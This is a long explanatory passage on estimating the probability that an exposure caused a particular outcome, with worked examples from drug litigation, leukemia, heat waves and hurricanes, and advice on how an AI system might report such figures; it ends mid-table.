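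The risks are also estimates. The drug benfluorex, sold in France as Mediator, was withdrawn after studies linked it to damaged heart valves. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg report two of these studies. A small case-control study gave an adjusted odds ratio of 17.1 (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 83). A study of more than a million diabetic patients gave a risk ratio of 3.1 (2.4 to 4.0) for hospital treatment of valve disease. If the adjustments removed all confounding, and the odds ratio is close to the risk ratio, the small study gives a lower limit of 94% (71% to 99%) on the probability that the drug caused a patient's valve disease. The large study gives a lower limit of 68% (58% to 75%). A patient would have to be told about an uncertain lower limit, which is hard to explain, but both studies put it above one half.

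### The no-prevention assumption

To turn the floor into an exact answer, analysts usually assume that X never prevents the event in anyone, an assumption called monotonicity. In the table with risks of 80% and 50%, this means that x − 30 is zero. X then causes the event in exactly 30 of the 80 people, so the probability of causation is 37.5%, the same as the fraction of risk.

Tian and Pearl regard "attributable fraction" as a misnomer because the number by itself only compares two rates. It measures attribution only if there is no confounding and the exposure never prevents the event, and they complain that the literature on attribution rarely states either assumption.

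Researchers can sometimes show that the no-prevention assumption is false. If X lowers the overall risk, for instance, it must prevent some events. But a higher overall risk doesn't show that the assumption is true, because X may be causing many events while preventing a few.

The assumption therefore has to rest on knowledge of how X works. It is easy to accept for asbestos and lung cancer, since nobody has a good reason to think that asbestos protects some people's lungs. It is less safe for a medicine that acts on the body in several ways, and might trigger a condition in some patients while holding it off in others. A small amount of prevention can matter a lot when the disease is rare. With risks of 3% and 2%, the probability of causation is 33% if X protects nobody, 50% if it protects one person in 200, and 67% if it protects one in 100. (Diseases that X merely brings forward cause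 a further problem, which the next section covers.)

### Combining a trial with people's own choices

People choose their own medicines, so assuming no confounding is often unreasonable. Tian and Pearl showed that analysts can do without this assumption if they have both a randomized trial and records of what happened to people in the same population who chose for themselves.

Their example is an invented lawsuit about Mr. A, who died after taking a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease. The manufacturer says its trial found only a slight increase in deaths. The plaintiff replies that Mr. A was not in the trial and had chosen the drug himself, so the court should also look at patients who chose for themselves whether to take it.

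| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 1,000 in the trial | 16 | 14 |
| Deaths per 1,000 among people who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

Together, the trial and the other records imply that the drug killed Mr. A, although each alone seems to help the manufacturer. The trial gives a fraction of risk of 12.5%. The other records seem even more favorable to the manufacturer, since people who chose the drug died much less often than people who avoided it.

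To see why, suppose 1,000 of 2,000 people choose the drug. According to the trial, 14 in every 1,000 would die if nobody took it, which is 28 people in all. Among the people who avoided the drug, 28 died. Those are all the deaths that would have happened without the drug, so none of the 1,000 users would have died without it. Two users did die, so the drug must have killed both. The trial results didn't show this because the trial included terminally ill patients, who in this story never choose the drug.

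The general formula does the same count. The probability of causation is at least

(share of everyone who died − share who would die if nobody took the drug) / share of everyone who took the drug and died

which here is (1.5% − 1.4%) / 0.1%, or 100%. The calculation doesn't use the no-prevention assumption.

Tian and Pearl acknowledge that they contrived these numbers, and a small change in them would overturn the result. If the trial had found 15 deaths per 1,000 without the drug instead of 14, the lower bound would have fallen from 100% to zero. Few trials are large enough to tell 14 deaths per 1,000 from 15. The two sets of data also have to describe the same population, but real trials often exclude the sickest patients. The example shows that a small fraction of risk in a good trial doesn't prove that X is an unlikely cause, but courts and AI systems will seldom have data good enough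 to repeat the calculation.

Tian and Pearl's results for the different combinations of data and assumptions fit in a small table:

| What the analyst can assume | With a trial or observational data alone | With both |
|---|---|---|
| No confounding and no prevention | Exactly the fraction of risk | Exactly the fraction of risk |
| No confounding | Bounds, with the fraction as the floor | Bounds, with the fraction as the floor |
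| No prevention | Anything from 0% to 100% | An exact value, after a correction for confounding |
| Neither | Anything from 0% to 100% | Bounds |

### Did emissions cause the 2003 heat wave?

Climate scientists took the fraction of risk from epidemiology and have mostly used it to describe kinds of events. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, argued that the fraction can also be applied to a single event that has occurred, as the probability that human emissions were a necessary cause of it.

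They argue that climate studies meet both assumptions that make the fraction exact. There is no confounding, because researchers set the emissions in their models themselves. For emissions to prevent a heat wave, there would have to be conditions under which it happens without emissions but not with them, with everything else the same. They consider this physically unrealistic for many kinds of events.

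They also define a probability of sufficient causation, which is the probability that X would have produced the event in a case where neither occurred. Under the same assumptions, it equals 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0). In their example, a man fires a gun in a place that looks deserted and hits somebody a kilometer away. The shot was almost certainly necessary for the injury, since the victim would otherwise be unharmed. But it was far from sufficient, because such a shot nearly always misses everyone.

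Hannart and colleagues suppose that a summer as hot as Europe's in 2003 comes once in 125 years with human influence and once in 1,250 years without it. The probability of necessary causation is then 90%, and the probability of sufficient causation is 0.7%. They conclude that emissions were very likely a necessary cause of the heat wave and almost certainly not a sufficient one.

The 90% is only an illustration, because the two return periods behind it were picked arbitrarily from wide ranges, 100 to 1,000 years with human influence and 350 to 2,500 years without it. Return periods of 250 and 1,000 years fit those ranges equally well and would have given 75%.

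The answer also changes with the definition of the event. If the event is at least one such summer in 200 years, its chance is about 80% with human influence and 15% without it. The probability that emissions are a necessary cause is then roughly 80%, as is the probability that they are a sufficient one. This calculation assumes a constant climate for two centuries, both with and without human influence, which Hannart and colleagues admit is unrealistic. Letting the climate warm gradually would mainly reduce the probability that emissions are sufficient.

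Hannart and Naveau (2017), in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes*, apply the same theory to long-term warming. If "global warming" means any upward trend, emissions are close to sufficient for it, but such trends are also common without them. If it means a trend at least as large as the observed one, emissions are almost certainly necessary but much less clearly sufficient. Hannart and Naveau choose a threshold in between, where the probability that emissions were both necessary and sufficient reaches 95%. For an Argentine heat wave in December 2013, the highest such probability they could get was 35%, and that required a threshold so low that the event would no longer be extreme. Choosing a threshold to get the strongest causal result is reasonable if the analyst discloses it. But the analyst has then chosen the question, and it may not be the one a user had in mind.

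Under this theory, a scientist could say not only that emissions made such summers more likely, but that they probably caused this one, meaning that it would not have happened without them. Hannart and colleagues think the common statement that emissions did not cause an event, but only raised the chance of events like it, is often too cautious and may be wrong. On their assumptions, if there is a 90% chance that the summer would have stayed below the threshold without emissions, a flat denial that emissions caused it is probably false.

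They are less convincing when they say that the new wording already accounts for uncertainty because the probability of causation is itself a measure of uncertainty. Someone still has to estimate p0 and p1, and the estimates may be poor. Suppose scientists think a risk ratio of 2 and a risk ratio of 10 are equally plausible. The corresponding fractions are 50% and 90%, so a reasonable overall probability is their average, 70%. (Averaging the ratios first gives 6, and a fraction of 83%, which is too high.) But a ratio known precisely to be 3.3 would also give 70%, and a user may want to know which is the case.

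### The National Academies' doubts

In 2016 the National Academies accepted that the fraction can be read as Hannart and colleagues propose, but doubted that this was wise. They found the fraction easiest to interpret for a class of events, where 80% means that four out of five events would not have happened without human influence. A statement about one real event is much stronger, and makes it easy to forget that the number came from a climate model. The National Academies add that Myles Allen's original 2003 argument for applying the fraction to individual events was a legal one. He equated an uninsured loss with the cost of insuring against a similar loss, which does not address the physics of a particular storm.

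They also cite several scientists who think the question may not make sense. Smoking affects the person who smokes, but human influence affects the whole climate, so it now affects every weather event. This is true, but it doesn't make the but-for question meaningless. Even if emissions affected every detail of a summer, it might still have passed a threshold of 1.6°C above average without them.

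A harder problem is what "the summer of 2003 without emissions" refers to. It could mean the same weather pattern in a slightly cooler world. The no-prevention assumption is then natural, because a cooler version of a summer can't pass a threshold that the warmer version missed. But weather is chaotic, so a century without emissions would have led to completely different weather in 2003, and some years that were in fact mild would have had heat waves. Compared with that world, emissions prevent some heat waves and cause others, so the no-prevention assumption is false.

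Dawid and Musio describe a model that fits this case, in which chance operates separately in the worlds with and without X. The probability of causation is then the chance that the event would not have happened without X. For the summer of 2003, using the return periods above, it is 99.9%. This is not stronger evidence that emissions caused the event, because the figure would still be 99.2% if the odds were one in 125 years with or without emissions. On this reading, anything that changes the course of the weather is almost certainly a cause of every rare event that follows, and hardly anybody who asks about climate change uses "cause" in that sense.

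The fraction of risk attributed to warming is a sensible answer about a single heat wave only if the comparison holds chance variation in the weather fixed. Hannart and colleagues present the assumption that warming never prevents an event as a fact about physics, but it is at least partly a choice about which world without warming to use for comparison. That choice is reasonable for heat but harder to defend for storms and local rain, because warming may shift a storm's path, sparing one town and flooding another.

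### Very rare events, lower risks and several causes

The fraction also has weaknesses even when all the assumptions hold. One is the bunching near 100% described earlier, which is worst for events that would be extremely rare without X. If X raises the chance of an event from one in a million to one in 10,000, the fraction is 99%, and if X raises it to one in 100, the fraction is 99.99%. Both figures are fine as probabilities of causation, because X was almost certainly necessary in either case. But they are poor measures of how much X changed the risk, which is one reason the National Academies prefer the risk ratio.

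Some rare events have a fraction well below 100%. Kiriliouk and Naveau (2019), in *Climate Extreme Event Attribution Using Multivariate Peaks-over-Thresholds Modeling and Counterfactual Theory*, show that the fraction depends on how quickly the chance of an event falls as its size increases. With a bell curve, as in many analyses of temperature, the fraction approaches 100% as the threshold rises. With a heavy-tailed curve, which often suits rainfall better, even enormous events remain possible without human influence. In their heavy-tailed example, where human influence stretches the scale by half, they report that the fraction levels off at around 70%, although under their formula it can still rise slowly toward a limit of 87% at much higher thresholds. A fraction of 70% for a record downpour may therefore reflect how rainfall is distributed rather than a weak effect of warming.

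The fraction also makes no sense as a probability when X lowers the risk. Warming has made severe cold less likely in many places. If it has halved the chance of a cold spell, the risk ratio is 0.5 and the fraction is 1 − 1/0.5, or −100%. Researchers usually replace negative values with zero. But zero is only the lower bound on the probability that X caused the event, and is exact only if X never causes such an event. Seat belts lower the risk of dying in a crash, but a seat belt may still cause a death by trapping a driver in a burning car. Setting negative values to zero also distorts summaries of many studies, because increases in risk count in full while decreases count as no effect.

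The probabilities for different causes don't have to add up to 100%, for the same reason that the shares for smoking and drinking added up to 142%. The National Academies describe an extreme event that requires both human-caused warming and an unusual pattern of sea temperatures such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Suppose the yearly chance is 2% with both, and 0.02% if either is missing. The fraction is then 99% for each cause. An AI system should not rescale such numbers to add up to 100%, because "warming caused it" and "El Niño caused it" can both be true.

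Risk ratios are easier to combine than fractions because they can be multiplied. If warming makes a flood three times as likely in El Niño years, and also makes El Niño years 1.2 times as common, then a year with both El Niño and a flood has become 3.6 times as likely. Since most attribution studies examine only human influence, a user who reads that the fraction for warming is 99% can easily conclude that El Niño had almost nothing to do with the flood.

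## Causes that hasten or intensify an event

The probability of causation assumes that an event either would or would not have happened without X. But many causes instead change when an event happens or how severe it is. *Causal models in epidemiology* gives the example of a workplace allergen that brings forward asthma a worker would eventually have developed anyway. If the worker asks an AI system whether the asthma would have happened anyway, "yes" would be true but would leave out the years of health the worker lost.

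### Extra cases and hastened cases

Suppose everyone in a group would fall ill at 75, or at 70 if exposed to some hazard. At age 72, all of the exposed people are ill and none of the unexposed are, so the fraction of risk attributed to the exposure is 100%. At age 80, everyone is ill, so the risk ratio is 1 and the fraction is zero. Each exposed person loses five healthy years, regardless of the age at which a researcher compares the groups.

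*Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) distinguishes extra cases from hastened ones. An extra case is someone who would not have fallen ill by the end of the study without the exposure. A hastened case is someone who would still have fallen ill by then, but later. The exposure helped cause both, but the fraction of risk includes only the extra cases. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* describes the difference as whether the exposure was necessary for the disease to occur at all, or only for it to occur when it did.

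This limits what we can conclude from assuming that X never prevents the disease. If that assumption holds and there is no confounding, the fraction of risk is exactly the probability that a patient would not have fallen ill *by the end of the study* without X. If falling ill sooner also counts as harm, the fraction is only a minimum for the probability that X harmed the patient. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005), courts do count it, since they treat an exposure as a cause if the event would otherwise have happened later.

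Greenland and Robins show how large the gap can be with an invented group of military personnel exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, none in the first five years and six in the last five. A perfect comparison group shows that 18 would have developed it without the radiation. That leaves six excess cases, so the fraction is 6/24, or 25%.

Two different accounts fit these numbers. The radiation may have brought on every case of leukemia five years sooner. In that case, all 24 patients fell ill five years early, and only the last six would otherwise have been free of leukemia at year 20. Or the radiation may have caused mutations in six people who would otherwise have stayed well, and done nothing to the other 18. It harmed all 24 patients under the first account but only six under the second. A larger study would not show which account is true,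 because it would only measure the same two totals more precisely.

Their most extreme example is rabies. Before modern life support, rabies killed everyone who developed symptoms. But infected Americans born in 1860 would all have died within the next 120 years anyway, so over that period rabies added no deaths, and the fraction of deaths attributed to it is zero.

### Do narrower time windows solve the problem?

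Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, wrote that one of the most common errors scientific experts make is to equate the attributable fraction with the probability of causation without qualification. He added that the error had spread into court precedents and legislation.

Tortini's *ALI Reporters Are Snookered by Racette Fallacy* (2015), a post on an injury-law blog, replies that researchers can calculate risk ratios within specific periods after exposure. It adds that many modern studies use survival analysis, which accounts for whether and when each person fell ill.

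This answers much of the objection. If the aging account of the leukemia cases is true, nobody would have fallen ill in the first ten years without the radiation, because the earliest exposed cases came after year five. So for any exposed person who fell ill before year ten, the fraction is 100% rather than 25%. A researcher with good data on when people fell ill would see that the radiation had done more than add six cases.

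But the reply doesn't work for every kind of hastening. Greenland and Robins also imagine an exposure that cuts everyone's remaining life in half, in a population where unexposed people die at a constant rate. Exposed people who are still alive then die at twice the rate of unexposed people. However narrow the window, the fraction calculated from these rates is 50%, although the exposure shortened every life. (Counting all deaths up to the average unexposed lifespan is worse. By then 86% of exposed people and 63% of unexposed people have died, which gives a fraction of 27%.)

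The same death rates would appear if the exposure left people's bodies unchanged but added a separate danger, as deadly as all the existing ones combined. The exposure would then have caused exactly half of the deaths. A researcher can't tell these possibilities apart from dates of death alone and needs to know how the exposure works.

*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* tests survival analysis on two pairs of twins, with one twin in each pair exposed. In the first pair, the exposed twin dies and the unexposed twin dies later. In the second pair, both twins survive the study. The exposure caused the only death among the exposed, so the correct fraction of exposed deaths caused by the exposure is 100%. The Cox model, a standard tool of survival analysis, gives a rate ratio of about 1.4, which implies a fraction of only 29%.

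A badly chosen time window can even make a harmful exposure look protective. In the group whose illness moved from age 75 to 70, a researcher who counted new cases between ages 74 and 76 would find none among the exposed, because they were all already ill.

Greenland and Robins accept that, under a broad range of biological models, a fraction based on rates is a better minimum than one based on total risk. An AI system should therefore prefer a study that uses time windows. But the result is still usually a minimum, and Greenland's criticism is correct whenever an expert presents that minimum as the probability of causation.

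### How much sooner?

Even a perfect probability of causation would leave out how much sooner the cause made the event happen. Greenland and Robins imagine a machine gun killing a soldier at the Somme ten seconds before a shell explodes in his trench. The probability that the bullet caused his death is 100%, whether he would otherwise have lived for ten more seconds or 70 more years. Similarly, Tay-Sachs disease and Huntington's disease both shorten the lives of nearly everyone who has them, but Tay-Sachs kills in early childhood, while people with the Huntington's gene usually live well into adulthood.

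When timing matters, one suggested measure is the average number of years of life lost. Researchers with a good comparison group can estimate it using ordinary methods, without knowing which cases would never have happened otherwise and which were hastened. But the average can't tell us how many years a particular patient lost. An average loss of two years could mean that everyone lost two years, or that one person in ten lost 20 and the rest lost none.

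Researchers also can't measure hastening by comparing patients' ages. In 2001 the neurologist Brad Racette and his colleagues concluded that welding accelerates Parkinson's disease, partly because 15 welders had fallen ill at a younger average age than other patients at the clinic. As Tortini points out, welding is physical work, so welders tend to be younger than the typical Parkinson's patient. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman illustrates the error by comparing nursery school pupils with commandos. The pupils who die are about 4 years old on average and the commandos about 28, but this doesn't mean that nursery school is more dangerous. Later studies found no association between welding and Parkinson's disease.

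An exposure can also make an illness worse without making it start sooner. Greenland and Robins suggest treating each degree of severity as a separate event with its own date, so that the exposure counts as a cause if, for example, a lung disease became severe sooner than it would have without the exposure.

### If all weather is affected

People usually care more about how severe a weather event is than about when it happens. The climate scientist Kevin Trenberth and others doubt that it makes sense to ask whether climate change affected a particular event, since it now affects them all. The National Academies agree that the idea of an unaffected event is hard to defend, but they think scientists can still speak clearly about changes in probability.

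Swain, Singh and colleagues (2020) write in *Attributing Extreme Events to Climate Change* that the answer to "did climate change cause this event?", taken very literally, is always no, because no extreme event has a single cause.

Both positions are defensible, but each gives the same answer for every event, so neither gives a user any information about the one they asked about. Warming affected both a heat wave that it made 3°C hotter and a cold spell that it made slightly milder. The useful information is the direction and size of the effect.

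In Trenberth's alternative, the storyline approach, researchers take the weather that occurred as given. If a hurricane came ashore at a certain point, they ask how much warmer seas strengthened it, how much more rain fell because the air held more moisture, and how much deeper the flood was because the sea had risen. The main scientific attraction of this approach is that researchers understand how warming changes heat and moisture much better than how it changes winds and storm tracks.

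For a hurricane, Swain and colleagues describe starting a model with the real state of the atmosphere five days before landfall, but with the warming trend removed from the sea temperatures. Researchers then compare the result with the storm in today's climate. For heat waves, they can force a climate model's winds to follow the real ones and run it with and without human emissions. According to Tandon, Linda van Garderen and her colleagues found with a storyline study that the European heat wave of 2003 and the Russian one of 2010 would have been 2.5°C to 4°C cooler in a world without climate change. (The figure of about 1°C given earlier for the Russian heat wave compares the 2000s with the 1960s, when humans had already warmed the climate, which explains part of the difference.)

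The storyline approach is particularly helpful when an event is too extreme for the usual statistics. In June 2021 a heat wave in the Pacific Northwest beat some local records by more than 6°C. The climate scientist Nicholas Leach told Tandon that in such cases a statistical model can give the event a zero chance both now and in the past, so the ratio of the two chances is not meaningful.

Leach and his colleagues used a weather forecasting model instead. When they started it three days before the peak, it closely reproduced the real heat wave, which made the study a storyline. When they started it two to four months earlier, the simulated weather could develop differently, which made the study more like an ordinary comparison of probabilities. They estimated that climate change had made the heat wave 1.3°C hotter and eight times as likely. World Weather Attribution, using its usual method,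 had earlier estimated that climate change made it at least 150 times as likely.

The 1.3°C figure is much easier to interpret than either ratio. With the same weather pattern and no warming, the places that beat their records by more than 6°C would still have beaten them by several degrees.

### Hurricane Harvey and Superstorm Sandy

A change in the chance of an event is easy to mistake for a change in its size. After Hurricane Harvey flooded parts of Texas in 2017, researchers estimated that about three-quarters of the risk of such rainfall was attributable to climate change, a risk ratio of 4. They multiplied this fraction by the estimated damage of $90 billion and attributed $67 billion to climate change.

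The fraction means that of every four storms that now bring at least as much rain as Harvey, three would have brought less than Harvey did without climate change. They might have brought only slightly less, which would still have caused a disastrous flood. Tandon's guide confuses this share of the chance with a share of the rain when it explains the fraction as meaning that climate change was responsible for three-quarters of the intense rainfall.

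Swain and colleagues show the difference with New York's flooding during Superstorm Sandy in 2012. Their figures, from a single analysis, give the effect of two centuries of sea-level rise:

| | Before sea-level rise | After sea-level rise | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of a flood as rare as Sandy's | about 2.3 m | about 2.8 m | 22% higher |
| Average wait for a flood as high as Sandy's | about 1,200 years | about 400 years | 3 times as likely |

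They point out that an increase of about 20% sounds modest and a tripling sounds very large, although both describe the same change. The fraction of risk attributable to sea-level rise is 67%, but the half meter it added is only about 18% of the flood's height. The Harvey method would therefore attribute two-thirds of Sandy's flood damage to sea-level rise, leaving only a third for the other 2.3 meters of water.

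Attributing 18% of the damage would be just as wrong, because damage doesn't rise in proportion to the water level. The last half meter may do very little to a house that is already flooded, or it may take the water over a wall. To estimate the added damage, researchers have to work out what the flood would have destroyed with and without the extra water, then subtract.

Researchers have done this kind of subtraction for heat deaths. Tandon describes a study of Switzerland's hot summer of 2022 that estimated deaths at the actual temperatures and at the lower temperatures expected without climate change. It found that 60% of the 623 heat-related deaths would have been avoided at the lower temperatures.

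By contrast, a study of the 2010 Russian heat wave multiplied 55,000 deaths by an 80% chance that the extreme heat would not have occurred without warming, and attributed almost 45,000 deaths to climate change. That calculation is right only if a summer just below the threshold for extreme heat would have killed nobody. Critics of the method have raised this objection, and some of the researchers who produced the Harvey estimate later warned that the fraction is generally unsuitable for measuring how much climate change contributed to a specific impact.

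### Did the weather pattern itself become more likely?

Storylines take the weather pattern as given, so they can't show whether warming made that pattern more or less common. Suppose warming makes a flood 1.5 times as likely when a certain kind of storm arrives, but also makes such storms half as frequent. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.5, as in the earlier El Niño example, gives 0.75, so floods from these storms have become rarer. A storyline study would correctly report that warming made the storm wetter, but a user could easily conclude that such floods are now more common.

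Scientists often know little about the ratio for the pattern. The National Academies think it may then be sensible to treat that ratio as 1, as one study of the California drought did. This is reasonable if the researchers state it openly. For summer heat waves, however, assuming a ratio of 1 would be a serious omission if Michael Mann is right that warming has made stuck weather patterns more frequent.

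Supporters and critics of storylines therefore worry about opposite errors. Leach told Tandon that ordinary probability studies often miss a real effect because their models simulate wind patterns poorly and noise hides the effect. Critics say storyline studies find effects that aren't there. Swain and colleagues describe a compromise in which researchers identify the essential ingredients of an event, such as high seas and strong onshore winds, and estimate how the chances of each occurring, and of them coinciding, have changed.

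In *Probabilistic storyline attribution using machine learning*, Loer, Schillinger and Sippel (2026) try to derive probabilities from a storyline. The same weather pattern can come with different temperatures, because temperature also depends on other conditions, such as how dry the soil is. They trained a neural network on 90 runs of a climate model to learn the range of European temperatures that goes with a given pattern at a given level of global warming. They can then hold the pattern fixed, change the level of warming, and compare how often the temperature passes a threshold.

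A case study of the 2003 heat wave estimates that the same weather pattern would bring 30.3°C in 2028 and 32.1°C in 2053, compared with 29.3°C in 2003. Under that pattern, heat like that of 2003 would be 2.1 times as likely in 2028 and 3.2 times as likely in 2053.

These ratios measure how much warming raised the chance of the heat under the 2003 pattern, so they aren't directly comparable with the much larger ratios of 100 or 150 reported for other heat waves. Because that pattern already brings great heat, the starting chance is high, which limits the ratio. If the starting chance were 30%, for example, warming could make the heat at most 3.3 times as likely. A user who sees a storyline ratio next to an ordinary one needs to know this.

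Loer and colleagues' method adds an uncertainty range and a probability to the storyline. They acknowledge that fixing the pattern leaves out any effect of warming on the winds, so the objection about the pattern still applies.

### When to answer "how much" or "how much sooner"

When most people reach an outcome eventually, an AI system should usually say how much sooner the cause brought it about. If someone asks whether smoking killed their grandmother at 84, the system can report how many years of life smokers like her lose on average, and explain that she may have lost far more or far fewer. It isn't helpful to point out that she would have died anyway.

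"Whether" is the better question when all that matters is whether something happened by a deadline. Greenland and Robins give the example of babies who die during delivery after doctors use the drug oxytocin. The drug's safety in this respect depends on whether more babies die before the end of delivery, not on whether an unavoidable death came an hour earlier.

When weather damage depends on a threshold, it can also be right to ask whether the damage would have happened without the cause. Suppose two houses stood in the path of Sandy's flood, one on open ground and one behind a wall 2.5 meters high. Without sea-level rise, the flood would have been half a meter lower, at 2.3 meters, and the wall would have stopped it. Sea-level rise therefore caused the flooding of the house behind the wall. The house on open ground would have flooded anyway, so its owner needs to know how much damage the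 extra half meter added.

As with the Russian heat wave, the user's purpose can determine which number to give. Swain and colleagues suggest that engineers who maintain an existing drain or dam need the change in probability, because its capacity is fixed. The change in size is more relevant to someone dividing up the cost of a past disaster. When a user asks only whether climate change caused a storm, the system should give the change in size if a study has estimated it, and say that the estimate takes the storm itself as given.

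Often the only published number is a risk ratio. The system should then report it as a change in chance, without converting it into a share of the rain, the deaths or the financial losses. For illnesses, it also should not subtract the fraction of risk attributed to the exposure from 100% and present the remainder as the chance that the exposure did no harm. For the leukemia patients, this subtraction would give 75%, but if the radiation aged everyone by five years, the true chance is zero.

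## Adding evidence about the particular case

The bounds so far are the same for everyone who was exposed and fell ill. But users can often supply facts that distinguish their case, such as their age, their dose or how soon they fell ill, and these can make the answer very different from the population figure.

### Finding people like the patient

Take again the disease that 3% of people get with X and 2% get without it, for which the probability of causation is at least 33%. Suppose that half of the population carries a gene variant that changes the effect of X:

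| | Risk with X | Risk without X | Lower bound on the probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 5% | 1% | 80% |
| Noncarriers | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Everyone | 3% | 2% | 33% |

The lower bound is 80% for an exposed patient who is a carrier and zero for one who is not. The upper bound is 100% in every row.

Data on the gene help even if nobody has tested the patient. Of 1,000 exposed people, 25 carriers and 5 noncarriers fall ill. X caused at least 20 of the carriers' cases, so the probability that it caused an untested patient's illness is at least 20 out of 30, or 67%. The original lower bound was only 33% because the cases that X prevented among noncarriers canceled out many of those it caused among carriers. Dawid and colleagues give the general formula and note that using group data never widens the interval for someone whose group is unknown.

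Data on how different types of people respond can occasionally settle what caused a particular outcome. Dawid, Murtas and Musio (2018), in *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, imagine a drug with which 30% of patients die, compared with 12% without it. From these figures alone, the probability that the drug caused the death of a patient who took it is at least 60%. But suppose half the patients are Type A and half are Type B. With the drug, 60% of Type A patients die and no Type B patients do. Without it, no Type A patients die and 24% of Type B patients do. If Ann took the drug and died, she must have been Type A, so she would have survived without it.

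### The reference class problem

The group that supplies the probabilities for a case is its reference class. Dawid and Musio say it should consist of people sufficiently like the person in question, but it is hard to say how similar is enough. Juanita is 55, weighs 176 pounds, has a total cholesterol of 250 and took 80 mg of Lipitor a day for three years. A study restricted to women who match her on every detail might have no participants.

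Narrower groups fit the patient better but provide less data. Suppose a study of 10,000 exposed and 10,000 unexposed people finds risks of 3% and 2%. The lower bound on the probability that exposure caused the patient's illness is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 44%. If only 100 exposed and 100 unexposed people resemble the patient, and five of the exposed and one of the unexposed fall ill, the lower bound rises to 80%. But its confidence interval runs from zero to about 98%, so we learn very little from the better-fitting group.

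Different groupings can also give different answers. Suppose the patient is a 60-year-old woman. Among women, the risk is 6% with X and 1% without it, which gives a lower bound of 83%. Among people over 50, the risks are 4% and 2%, which gives 50%. Both figures are correct for their groups, and she belongs to both groups. Figures for women over 50 would be better, but we can't work them out from the other two sets. If the population has equal numbers of younger and older men and women, the lower bound for women over 50 could be anything from 0% to 100%.

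Dawid and Musio think the philosophical puzzles about one person's "individual risk" can largely be ignored in practice. That is reasonable when sensible groupings give similar answers, but not when the answers range from 50% to 83%. There is no formula for finding the right grouping, so the best an AI system can do is match on characteristics that are known to change the effect of X and that good studies have measured, and choose them before looking at the results. If two defensible groupings still give different figures, it should report both.

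### Checking the steps in between

An intermediate step is something that X causes and that in turn leads to the event. In an example from *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators*, prescribing a medicine raises the share of children who are healthy from one third to two thirds. Ann was prescribed the medicine and is healthy, so the chance that the prescription is the reason is at least 50%.

Suppose that children can get the medicine only by prescription. Of 60 sick children with a prescription, 30 take the medicine and all recover. The other 30 don't take it, and 10 of them recover anyway. Of the 40 who recover, 20 recover because of the prescription, since 10 of the 30 who take the medicine would have recovered without it. If we know only that Ann had a prescription and recovered, the probability that the prescription caused her recovery is therefore 50% (20 out of 40). It rises to 67%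 (20 out of 30) if we learn that she took the medicine, and falls to zero if we learn that she didn't.

So a missing step can rule X out, but a step that did occur usually adds only modest support. If the medicine instead worked through a long chain of similar steps, and somebody confirmed every one in Ann's case, the lower bound would rise only from 50% to 58%.

Which step one checks also matters. The same paper describes 121 dominoes in a row, each of which has a 99.5% chance of falling if its neighbor falls and a 0.5% chance if it doesn't. Somebody knocked over the first domino, and the last one is down. The probability that the first brought down the last is at least 46.1%. Finding the second domino down raises this minimum only to 46.3%, because that domino was almost sure to fall. Finding the 61st down raises it to 50.1%. An AI system should therefore ask about facts that could easily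 have turned out either way.

Knowing how a step works in general can narrow the bounds on the probability of causation, even if nobody observed that step in the particular case. Suppose the drug in Ann's fatal case can kill only by triggering a complication, which occurs in 25% of people who take the drug and 2.5% of people who don't. With the complication, 90% die, and without it, 10% do. Out of 100 people who take the drug, 30 die, but the drug can be responsible for at most about 23 of those deaths, because only 25 people had the complication and 90% of them died. Dawid, Murtas and Musio calculate that the upper bound on the probability that the drug caused the death falls from 100% to 76%, while the lower bound stays at 60%.

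Data on an intermediate step narrow the bounds less reliably if X can also act by other routes. Murtas, Dawid and Musio (2016), in *New bounds for the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis*, give one example in which such data lower the upper bound on the probability that X caused the event from 100% to 81%. In another, their formula gives an upper bound of 95%, which is higher than the 88% obtained by ignoring the step. They recommend calculating both bounds and using the lower one. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends this kind of work to causes and outcomes with more than two possible values. It uses a computer to search for the lowest and highest probabilities that fit the available data on groups and steps.

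### Timing, dose and re-exposure

Doctors who suspect a drug reaction look at how the illness behaved. One way to combine such evidence with a population figure is Bayes's theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if X was the cause / chance of the evidence if it wasn't)

Suppose a patient develops a rash on a drug, and the fraction of risk is 33%. If the no-prevention assumption holds, the odds that the drug was the cause are 1 to 2. The patient stops taking the drug, and the rash clears up. Later the patient takes the drug again, and the rash returns. Suppose a rash returns 80% of the time if the drug caused the first one and 5% of the time if it didn't. The rash's return then multiplies the odds by 16, raising them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the rash had not returned, the probability would have fallen to about 10%.

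Re-exposure is strong evidence because it shows the same person with and without the drug, though at different times. It is much weaker for a complaint that comes and goes. If the rash had a 40% chance of returning by itself, the probability that the drug caused it would rise only to 50%.

Improvement after stopping a drug is usually weaker evidence of causation than a reaction that returns when the drug is restarted, because many complaints clear up without any change in treatment. A lack of improvement doesn't rule out the drug as the cause if the damage is permanent.

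Timing is most useful for ruling causes out. Lung cancer takes a long time to appear after asbestos exposure, so asbestos is an unlikely cause of a tumor found two years after the first exposure. But an illness appearing after an exposure is weak evidence by itself that the exposure caused it, because coincidental cases also appear after the exposure.

A reaction that worsens when the patient takes more of the drug is evidence that the drug caused it. The dose also helps to determine the reference class. In the Lipitor litigation, the court held that the plaintiffs had not shown that daily doses of 10, 20 or 40 mg could cause diabetes, but it was willing to consider the question for 80 mg.

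### Biological markers

A biological marker is a measurable sign, such as an antibody or a pattern of cell damage. It helps to identify the cause only if it is more common in cases that X caused than in other cases. If a man with cancer already knows that he inhaled asbestos, finding the fibers in his lungs may not help to show whether asbestos caused the cancer.

Researchers can test a marker by treating the illness with the marker as a separate outcome. Return to the disease with risks of 3% and 2%, and suppose the cases divide as follows:

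| | Risk with X | Risk without X | Fraction of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
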